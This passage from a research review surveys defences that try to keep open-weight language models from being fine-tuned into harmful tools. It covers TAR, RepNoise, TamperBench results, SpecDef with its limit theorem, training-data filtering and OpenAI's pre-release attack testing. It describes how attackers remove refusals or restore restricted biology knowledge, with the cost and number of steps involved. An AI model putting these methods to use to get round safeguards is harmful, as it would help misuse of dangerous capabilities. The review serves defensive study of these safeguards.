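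### Safes rated in minutes

Qi and colleagues suggest that inventors say exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, without requiring it to resist every attack. They compare this with how testing laboratories rate safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer knows that it may fail against a longer attack or a tool that wasn't on the list.

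A comparable rating for a weight-level safeguard would include the number of steps, the kinds of modification tested and the data the attacker had. "Resists thousands of steps" is incomplete on its own, just as "resists burglars for 15 minutes" would be if the testers had used only a screwdriver. The rating would also have to reflect the worst result, because an attacker can pick the most effective method. An average over TAR's 28 test attacks in biology is a poor guide to that result, since 20 of them used the same data with different settings and only two used the less resource-intensive kind of fine-tuning that worked.

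A safe that can resist a break-in for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring a guard in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model, so a rating in fine-tuning steps can only describe how much work it takes to remove the safeguard. Such a rating would still help a developer decide what to release, as long as nobody reads it as a guarantee that the safeguard will hold.

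### TamperBench

The 2024 re-evaluation covered two of the dozens of defences that researchers have proposed. Each defence tends to come with its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common set of attacks and measurements, *TamperBench*, and presented the results at the KDD conference that August.

One study tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. For each pairing of model and attack, a program ran 40 trials to search for the most effective settings, about 7,560 trials in all. This search is closer to what a determined attacker would do than running a fixed list of attacks.

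They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a hard general-knowledge test. Without such a limit, a search can find models that agree to everything but are too damaged to give useful answers. When the program maximised harmfulness alone, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

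All 21 models failed, with worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size doesn't seem to help.

TAR did slightly better than the other defences, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, against about 0.45 for the undefended version. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is relative to each model's starting point, so an attacker who succeeds against the TAR model still ends up with a poor model. They would do better to attack the undefended original, which anyone can also download.

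Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, destroyed most of the Llama models' ability but still left them harmful after tampering. With four others, the two chat models' average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered this average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

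The defences did better against a weak attack, in which the attacker had at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful. After a search for better defensive settings, a method called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut another's from 0.39 to 0.22. The same tuned defences failed against the full attack, where every score was at least 0.82. These methods can therefore protect against some careless fine-tuning, which might make them useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but they don't protect released weights from someone who wants to remove the refusals.

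TamperBench doesn't include RepNoise. For TAR, it measures refusals, where TAR's developers had claimed only a small improvement. It doesn't retest their main claim, which was about restricting knowledge, so the evidence against that claim still comes mainly from Qi and colleagues. TamperBench also doesn't test models trained on data that had been filtered to remove dangerous subjects.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that such defences also fail against simpler methods that involve no fine-tuning. These methods raised attackers' success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than the other defences. On one test, attacks succeeded 26% of the time against TAR, compared with 73% against SEAM, a newer defence.

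### Why outside tests give lower numbers

Casper and colleagues found in their survey that safeguards lasted several hundred steps at best in second-party tests, far fewer than inventors often report. Hossain and colleagues cite this gap as a reason for building TamperBench. Casper is an author of both works, so they are not fully independent. But TAR's inventors now report a similar figure in a later version of their paper, where the safeguard holds consistently for 500 steps and results vary widely by 1,000.

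Some of the gap between the claims and the independent results comes from ordinary mistakes. TAR's inventors found that standard software had been overriding their random settings, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. Nobody would have noticed this from the published numbers. Such mistakes are a sign of a young field, and better tools and shared tests should make them less common.

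Another part would remain even if everyone tested carefully. Inventors test against a finite list of attacks, which they stop adding to when the paper is due, and they improve the defence against the attacks they know about. Outside testers start from the finished defence and look for whatever it missed, as a real attacker would. The same thing happened with defences against images altered to fool image classifiers. Qi and colleagues note that researchers have been breaking these defences one after another for years, often with slight changes to known attacks.

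Developers can reduce this bias by seriously attacking their defence before publishing it, and TAR's developers did this more than most. They tested far more attacks than Rosati and colleagues had, added new ones when they found something that broke an early version, and published the two attacks that still worked. Outside testers nevertheless got past TAR by repeating attacks that its developers had tested.

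### The defenders' reply

TAR's developers accept that their safeguard can be broken and that, once broken, it stays broken. They say it increases the initial effort an attack takes and supplements other measures. They also note that the attacks simulated in training lasted only 64 steps, so resisting 500 steps goes far beyond what the model was trained against.

The TAR paper's comparison with earlier methods supports its claims. In one test, an attacker recovered the knowledge hidden by LLMU, an older unlearning method, in under 20 steps. Raising that to 500 steps is a 25-fold improvement, but it is much less impressive in money, since 500 steps on a model of this size takes roughly half a GPU-hour, or about $1. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but so would defending it.

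When TAR does keep restricted knowledge hidden from an attacker, the attacked model tends to lose its other abilities too. TAR's inventors regard this as the attacker's problem, but honest users could also ruin their copy if some restricted material got into their own training data.

The methods can still improve, as Qi and colleagues agree. One attack defeated an early version of TAR, raising the model's WMDP-Bio score to 58.7%. After TAR's developers added a short version of that attack to the training, the full attack raised the score to only 29.7%. The average score across all 26 attacks in the revised paper also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%, so the fix helped against more than one attack. The developers also tried lengthening the simulated attacks used in training from 8 steps to as many as 64, and each increase extended the period in which the attacker made no progress.

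These are grounds for optimism, but this kind of patching only works before release. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that defences built in before release may share limits against attackers who adapt to them. Several different methods have now failed in similar ways, which is consistent with that suggestion but does not prove it.

Longer simulated attacks also require more computing from the developer. TAR's main training used 750 rounds of 64 steps, or 48,000 simulated steps, not counting the work of correcting the weights. Qi and colleagues overcame TAR's safeguards with five runs of 1,000 steps, and with the improved schedule a single run was enough. The developer therefore did roughly 10 to 50 times as much computing as the attacker, though steps in training and in attacks may differ in size. For the attacker to need more computing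 than the developer, a method's resistance would have to grow much faster than the computing used to train it. The inventors ran too few tests to show whether TAR's could.

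## Spectral deformation: a defence with a proof, and a proof of its limit

Testers broke RepNoise and TAR individually, which leaves open whether another way of slowing an attacker's training would have held. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to answer part of that question mathematically in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. The group studied convergence-rate control, which means changing a model before release so that any later training needs many more steps to succeed. They built such a defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), and proved that an informed attacker can undo it.

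### Why sharp curvature slows training

A model's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape, and its weights as a position on it. Each training step measures the slope at the current position and moves downhill. That measurement is accurate only nearby, so where the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot the valley floor and land higher on the other side. The rate at which the slope changes is called curvature, and the curvature constant L is an upper limit on it. The recommended step size is 1/L. With steps larger than 2/L, training can diverge, with the error growing instead of shrinking.

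One sharply curved direction slows progress in all the others, because the same step size applies to all of them. Suppose a valley has a curvature of 1 both along its length and across it. With a step size of 1, the first step reaches the lowest point. If the curvature across the valley rises to 100, the step size has to fall to about 0.01. Each step then covers only 1% of the remaining distance along the valley, so covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps.

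Below a certain step size, which developers can find by experiment, the model also stops learning altogether. SpecDef is meant to make the curvature so sharp that any step small enough to be stable is too small to be useful.

### Two bounds on the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues start from two standard results about k, the number of steps that is enough to train a model. Let d be the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants, and let ε be how far short of perfect the attacker is willing to stop. For ordinary training on any smooth surface, the worst-case bound is

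k = (L × d / ε)²

For an accelerated method that builds up momentum, on a bowl-shaped surface, it is

k = √(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1

(In the first formula ε is the remaining slope, and in the second it is the remaining excess error.)

If L rises a hundredfold, the worst-case bound is multiplied by 100², or 10,000, so 50 steps become 500,000. The accelerated bound is multiplied by only about √100, or 10, so 99 steps become 999. The paper's appendix also gives a tighter worst-case bound, which grows in proportion to L if the starting error stays the same. SpecDef keeps the starting error the same, so a multiplier of 100 is more realistic for ordinary training than 10,000.

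Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough for the attacker to succeed, but neither proves that fewer would fail. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier curvature-based defence: an attacker whose guaranteed progress is slow may still progress quickly in practice. The paper also derives limits on how fast the attacker can progress, and concludes that a defence needs gentle slopes around the released weights as well as sharp curvature. Its proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface with a single lowest point, which real language models don't have, but the objection doesn't depend on that assumption.

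The proof behind SpecDef shows that a developer can make the curvature as sharp as they like, but the evidence that this stops an attacker comes mostly from experiments.

### Raising the curvature without changing the answers

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches the input more in some directions than in others. The matrix's singular values measure this stretching. Rosati and colleagues proved that the sharpest curvature of the error surface has a lower bound that rises with the largest singular value of a suitable weight matrix. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers, typically by 10,000 or more, and adds a layer next to each altered layer to cancel the extra stretching.

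Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b × the input. With a = 1 and b = 1, the output equals the input, and adding 0.001 to b changes the output by 0.1%. With a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001, the output is the same as before, but adding 0.001 to b makes it 11 times as large. This rescaling makes no difference to someone who only runs the model, but it means that tiny weight changes during training wreck it.

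Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, takes under 15 seconds. TAR, by comparison, simulates tens of thousands of attack steps. SpecDef also damages the model far less than TAR does. Even with a multiplier of one billion, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about one percentage point.

SpecDef doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it does nothing to stop people from getting harmful answers by wording their requests cleverly. It also shouldn't be expected to stop methods that remove refusals without training.

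### The relearning comparison

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences by trying to restore knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio. They used models already released by the defences' inventors or other researchers, so they couldn't have weakened a competing defence by implementing it badly. Each attack ran for up to 510 steps and stopped early if the model scored above 60% or broke down. They ran each attack three times at each of several step sizes. The table gives the fastest average result for each defence. Most of the unfamiliar names are unlearning methods, and only some of their inventors had claimed that the methods would survive retraining.

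| Defence | Score at release | Fewest steps to pass 60% | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 10 | 61% |
| ELM | 20% | 20 | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 23 | 65% |
| RR | 25% | 23 | 61–64% |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 62–63% |
| SimNPO | 34% | 30 | 62% |
| NPO | 28% | 40 | 62% |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43 | 63% |
| GradDiff | 23% | 50 | 62% |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 62–64% |
| Filtered training data (a different model) | 41% | 126 | 62% |
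| SpecDef, added to ELM | 20% | never; model broke down by step 10 | 17–20% |

At the smallest step size, seven of these defences, including TAR and RepNoise, lasted all 510 steps. TAR finished that test at only 31%. A researcher who tested only that step size would have reported success, but an attacker can choose a larger one.

The step counts probably exaggerate how quickly dangerous knowledge comes back. The attacks trained the model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, and it was tested on 255 others. An undefended model's score rose from 48% to 61% in ten steps, which is surely too few to learn much biology, so some of the gain must come from adapting to the test. The ranking of the defences is more informative than the step counts.

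SpecDef counts a broken model as a successful defence. This is reasonable because an attacker wants a model that works, but the attacker still has the original download and can try something else. The defence also has to be strong enough, since too weak a version can even speed up training. On gpt-oss-20b, one version failed to prevent retraining, while a version ten times stronger made every run break down. At full strength, SpecDef also withstood three newer training methods designed to cope with uneven curvature, two of which were very effective against the older defences.

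Earlier defences also did poorly in other tests. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) followed 72 attacks on defended models, and every attack left the model more harmful than it was at release. Six defended versions of a Llama 3.1 model finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. Some of the attacked models had also lost ability, so a high harmfulness score didn't always mean the model was useful.

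### What an informed attacker has to pay

Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide SpecDef's changes, and they accept that it isn't secure against someone who recognises them. Their limit theorem shows that a cleverer version wouldn't be secure either against an attacker with sufficient knowledge, who could bring the curvature back down, as SpecDef raised it, without changing the model's answers. The resources this takes grow only linearly with model size. The attacker has to train a larger model, but not a vastly larger one. Squaring the strength of the defence, for example from 1,000 to 1 million, only about doubles the total model size that the theorem requires.

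A companion theorem shows that developers of standard networks cannot avoid this by raising the curvature in some other way. Only the weight matrices can raise it without limit, because the data has a maximum size and the fixed operations between layers can add only a limited amount of curvature. The proof assumes well-behaved components of the kind that nearly all current models use, so a very unusual design might be an exception.

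Cohen's theorem shows that no virus detector can be perfect, but not how much effort evasion takes. With this result, researchers can measure the resources needed to undo the defence. They did so on a model with 360 million parameters whose refusals normally disappear within ten training steps. They applied SpecDef to all its layers at three strengths, each ten times the last. Undoing it took a model about 4, 6 and 10 times as large as the defended one. In the most demanding case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes.

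Those three figures rise faster than the theorem's slow growth would suggest. The researchers attribute this to moderate stretching in many layers, which multiplies together and makes training unstable. If the pattern continued, very strong versions could take a lot of computation to undo, but three results from one small model aren't enough to tell whether it would. The group also tested the attack on a model with 8 billion parameters, but had enough computing power to do so with only one defended layer. The attack worked, and relearning then took between 30 and 130 steps.

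At the earlier estimate of about $1 for 500 steps on a model with 8 billion parameters, a 100-step attack costs about $0.20. Making it ten times as expensive would raise that to $2, and a hundred times to only $20. The main obstacle is expertise, since the attacker has to know that someone has raised the curvature and understand how to reverse it. But only one person needs that expertise if they are willing to upload the result.

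The theorem assumes that the attacker has all the weights and can change the model freely. The analysis leaves out attackers who would not need to defeat the safeguard because they can afford to train a comparable model from scratch or can copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Which defences the theorem covers

The main text of the paper claims that the attack works against any method that tries to maximise the time needed for harmful training, but the theorems cover only defences that slow training by raising the sharpest curvature while leaving the model's answers unchanged.

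RepNoise, TAR and most of the other defences in the table don't work that way. When Rosati and colleagues examined the weights of earlier defended models, the singular values looked much like those of the undefended model. These defences seem instead to make the loss surface unusually flat in the directions that matter for harmful training. Rosati and colleagues accordingly concede in the appendix that the theory "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". They also tried a different attack, based on the same theory, on seven of these defences in conditions where ordinary training had failed for 510 steps. Six passed 60% after an average of 23 to 196 steps. TAR averaged 51%, and some of its runs broke down. This is good evidence against those seven defences but doesn't prove anything about future ones.

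The paper extends its theorem to the broad claim by arguing that the other ways of slowing training are unpromising. A developer could try to trap the attacker's training in a poor local minimum, but these are rare and hard to find. Moving the weights further from the attacker's goal has worked badly in practice, and other researchers have broken defences that scramble the gradient. These are sensible reasons for pessimism, but they summarise experience so far and don't prove the claim.

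Nguyen and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider the limit theorem consistent with their own view that curvature alone is not enough. Their defence, BECON, combines sharp curvature with flat regions, or plateaus, around the released weights, and they report strong resistance with most of the model's usefulness intact. The limit theorem doesn't directly cover the plateaus, but the Rosati group expects flatness to be even easier to undo than sharpness. The group's attack on the seven older defences gives some support to that prediction, but outsiders will need to test BECON to tell whether it is an exception.

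The theorem also doesn't cover leaving knowledge out of the training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this can't guarantee slow recovery by itself. They constructed a tiny model that contains no information about its target and still learns it in one step. They also note that the same model can be written in many ways that give identical answers but train at different speeds. If an attacker can easily switch between these versions, a guarantee has to hold for the one that trains fastest. They present this as a limit on what developers can certify, and accept that removing information may still slow attacks.

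### Accidents and honest users

Rosati and colleagues also distinguish safety from security, and they recommend convergence-rate control only for safety, where it could stop people from removing a model's refusals by accident. They think that even a large training bill would deter only motivated attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wanted help with weapons.

SpecDef is an awkward tool even against accidents, because it blocks all training, not just harmful training. If a firm tried to fine-tune the model on customer-service transcripts, the model would keep its refusals, but only because it would break down before learning anything. Many people choose open-weight models so that they can adapt them. SpecDef would suit a model that people are meant to run as released, provided they accept the extra size. Applying it to every layer of the small test model increased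 the parameter count from 360 million to 876 million.

A slowdown tied to particular kinds of data would be much more useful. The group suggested this and published a follow-up on it in July 2026. According to their October paper, such guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack. That may be enough to guard against accidents, since an honest firm will probably train in an ordinary way, but an attacker can choose a method that violates the assumptions.

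### How far this supports the word "structural"

The limit theorem is the closest thing so far to a proof that attackers have a structural advantage. It applies to any method that works by raising curvature, including those not yet invented, so a developer can't avoid it with a better version of SpecDef. The result depends on two conditions. The attacker has every weight and can rewrite the model as freely as the developer did, which lets them reverse the change, and the developer can't respond afterwards.

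Relative cost fits the definition of offense-dominant less well. SpecDef takes seconds to apply, and a stronger version takes no longer, so the attacker may well spend more than the developer. But no known version costs an informed attacker more than a trivial sum to break. The theorem makes it unlikely that increasing the strength will change this, although the faster growth seen in the small model leaves some doubt.

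A developer also has more to prove than an attacker. An attacker only has to prove that one route works, and an upper bound on the number of steps needed is enough for that, while a developer has to rule out fast progress by every route the attacker might take. Cryptographers deal with the same difficulty by basing their codes on long-unsolved problems, but none of the defences in the comparison has such a basis. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking to encryption and secure hardware for real guarantees, which would mean giving up some of the free access that defines an open-weight model.

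## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

RepNoise, TAR and SpecDef are all applied to a model after its main training. In August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance*, which tests an earlier intervention. They removed biology text that might be relevant to weapons from the training data, then trained language models from scratch. Afterward, they fine-tuned the models on the same kind of text to see how much of the knowledge came back.

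### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Fine-tuning mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has, and that a little more training brings those abilities back. An attacker who removes this wrapper doesn't have to teach the model anything, which is why 100 harmless examples were enough to revive harmful answers in the RepNoise model.

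If a model never learned a subject, fine-tuning it on harmless examples won't help an attacker, who has to supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia articles, and the filtered models' scores on the restricted subject did not improve. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence applied after training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text.

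A capable model might still work out some of what the filter removed. One reader of the team's announcement objected that a model that understood physics and chemistry well could reconstruct dangerous facts if someone asked in general terms, and that preventing this would mean removing the science too. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, so none of these models could reason well enough for the experiment to settle the question.

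### How the filter worked

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. The team used the same design and settings for every model, so differences in the results should come from the data.

The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for about 6,000 keywords, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data, as about 91% did.
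2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and discards those it judges likely to cover the restricted subject.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The keyword search is cheap enough to run on ordinary processors.

The main filtered models relied less on the classifier than this description suggests. For the 500 billion tokens of web text, the team discarded every document that the keyword search caught, 8.42% of the total. In the final stage, the "strong" filter also discarded every document the search caught, removing 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter kept those the classifier judged harmless and removed 4.96%. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by keywords alone removed many benign documents.

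When they filtered the training data, O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, in EleutherAI's blog post about the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, the team mentions a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter.

The team also found a flaw in WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The flaw makes scores on the standard test, which TAR's and SpecDef's developers also used, harder to interpret.

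### Ten thousand steps

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The test favoured the attacker because the WMDP-Bio questions come from the same body of papers. The filtered models learned some of the material but still ended up scoring noticeably below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of the same training. The team estimates that filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences applied after training. They did not test TAR, which they considered too resource-intensive and delicate.

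How much of an advantage filtering gives depends on the attack. When Rosati and colleagues compared models by training them on questions in the test's format, the protection from filtering lasted only 126 training steps.

O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 training steps is not very much, since anyone who can run 100 almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands at little extra cost. They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in, though nobody has measured how much effort an effective collection would take. EleutherAI therefore claims "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and hopes this is enough against attackers who are short of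 data.

### Putting the documents in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing information in the model's prompt, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them, because filtering had not damaged their ability to read. An AI agent that can search the web may find such documents by itself.

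Circuit breaking helped here because it made models fail even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best results across the attacks tested. But an attacker can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then supply the documents in the prompt. No defence in the study, including the combination, withstood both steps together.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had an AI model rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the restricted subject. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

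In 2025 the team played down the problem of supplied documents, arguing that a person who has the documents can read them. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that he had generalised too much from the chatbots of summer 2025. AI agents now help him enormously with his experiments even though he knows how to program, so an attacker who already has the relevant papers could also gain a lot from a capable model. He worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and now considers filtering insufficient by itself for open-weight models.

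### What a filter can remove

Filtering training data seems to work for specific facts but not for behavioral tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They tentatively suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of those documents. A model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without such facts.

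A narrow subject may be harder to remove than a broad one. Casper and colleagues report that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards, possibly because the model can learn most of what it needs from the rest of the field, which is still in the data. A developer can remove more of the field, but that makes the model less useful to honest scientists.

Cybersecurity is harder still, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered papers on cybersecurity, virology and nuclear physics out of a model's training data, which made the model worse at predicting text on each subject. But a model that predicts research papers poorly may still be good at finding flaws in software, and it can learn a good deal about flaws from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues warn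 that perhaps no method can separate wanted from unwanted abilities when they overlap heavily.

### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same month as the *Deep Ignorance* paper, and its researchers found that reducing the biology in the training data had made little difference. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology-related datasets. It had not done so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar scores on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse on biology if the reduction had worked. Once both models had stopped refusing, they performed about equally well, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

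The amount removed is probably the main reason the results differ. Facts recur across many documents, so a model trained on 50 accounts of something instead of 100 will probably still learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many irrelevant ones. OpenAI also filtered hazardous material from the gpt-oss data, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o, but didn't disclose how much the filter removed. If o4-mini's data had gone through a similar filter, the comparison measured only the effect of halving what that filter left.

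OpenAI's comparison was also less controlled, because it compared two products that may differ in many ways besides their training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained the same model on different data. If gpt-oss would have been better at biology than o4-mini without filtering, the filtering could have had a real effect despite the equal scores.

Filtering may have less effect on stronger models. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters and extensive training in reasoning, and some of OpenAI's tests involved troubleshooting laboratory work, where general reasoning can make up for missing facts. Neither study can show whether this happened. Casper and colleagues conclude only that filtering can work but may be sensitive to how developers do it, and they complain that developers publish too little for a precise comparison.

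### What the 2026 studies add

Later experiments mostly support the claim that filtering gets more effective as models grow, at least up to a few billion parameters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering out whole documents left the largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering out individual words and phrases, which also catches medical remarks in documents on other subjects, lowered that fraction to one seven-thousandth. Roland and colleagues found the effect also grew with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but have not checked whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models.

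The results on tampering are less encouraging. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing RMU, an unlearning method, while reversing the finer filtering took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to undo document filtering in a model with a billion parameters. They then added active suppression, in which ordinary training was interrupted every 50 steps by one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the requirement to about 2.1 million tokens. The twentyfold gain is impressive, but it was only threefold in their smallest model, and 2.1 million tokens is still about 0.01% of the text the billion-parameter model had trained on.

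These figures are hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. The medical studies stopped once a filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can get much of the way there by learning the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions. Those models were also larger and had been trained on far more text, so there may have been more to restore.

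Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. The developers of two open-weight biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left out certain viral data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost at most $79 for the largest size.

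The computing needed for recovery rose steeply with model size, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But larger models also take more computing to train. Recovery in the largest model took less than 0.5% of the computing used to train it, as estimated by the usual rule of thumb.

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Fine-tuning text needed to match an unfiltered model |
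|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to weapons | Not matched after 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens; 2.1 million with suppression |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times as much as for unlearning; 13 times with finer filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

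Filters also miss some dangerous text. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, so that some of this text got past the filter, the model learned the dangerous subjects about as well as an ordinary model does in 85% of its training. Their own method, GRAM, steers what the model learns about each dangerous subject into a separate module, which the developer can delete before release. It reduced the figure to 60%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar advantage for methods that confine knowledge to a removable part of the model. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, but says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

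### Who filters, and how much

Many developers filter their training data to some extent, but outsiders can seldom tell how thoroughly. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, says of the big AI companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributes the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims. The gpt-oss result shows that a developer can truthfully announce that it filtered its data and still release a model that contains knowledge of the subject.

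The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends data curation as a leading safeguard, used with others because a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien fears that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution. A commenter on his post noted that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has said it filtered data to limit a new model's hacking ability. The commenter thought the results on Moonshot's own tests looked weak. Hacking is also one of the abilities that filtering seems least suited to removing.

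### A key that people can look up

Filtering comes closer than the other defences to overturning the structural claim, but undoing it still takes far less training than getting the capability without the model. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. It did not fully restore the knowledge, so a complete recovery would take more tokens, but it would have to take about 1,800 times as many before training a new model became the better option.

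The cost of an attack is closer to the cost of building the defence. Running the filter took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, roughly 85 times the 34 or so GPU-hours that the attacks took. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack would cost less than $100, but only if the attacker already has suitable data. At $2 per GPU-hour the filter cost under $6,000, so an attacker who did have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data would pay more than the defender. The same is not true of RepNoise, TAR or SpecDef.

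How well filtering holds up then depends on how hard it is for attackers to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. Most of what a filter removes was on the public web, and the viral proteins in Maiwald and colleagues' study were mostly in public databases. One person could also assemble a good collection and share it, or upload the retrained model. For published science, therefore, filtering makes an attack harder but doesn't change who has the advantage. It should hold up better for knowledge that few people have written down, because an attacker would first have to obtain it.

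Better models may erode even this protection, because they can do more with the documents a user gives them. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work only for a time. He thinks a robust solution would also have to keep a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt. That would mean suppressing an ability the model has, and attackers with the weights have so far been good at undoing suppression.

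## The release of gpt-oss: deciding as if the safeguards will fail

Even filtering, the most durable defence so far, leaves a developer unsure how long the protection will last. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would defeat the safeguards and tested how dangerous the model could then become. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the tests at OpenAI, report that the results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

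### Attacking the model before release

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. That rate describes only the released version, which attackers can change. Wallace and colleagues instead trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

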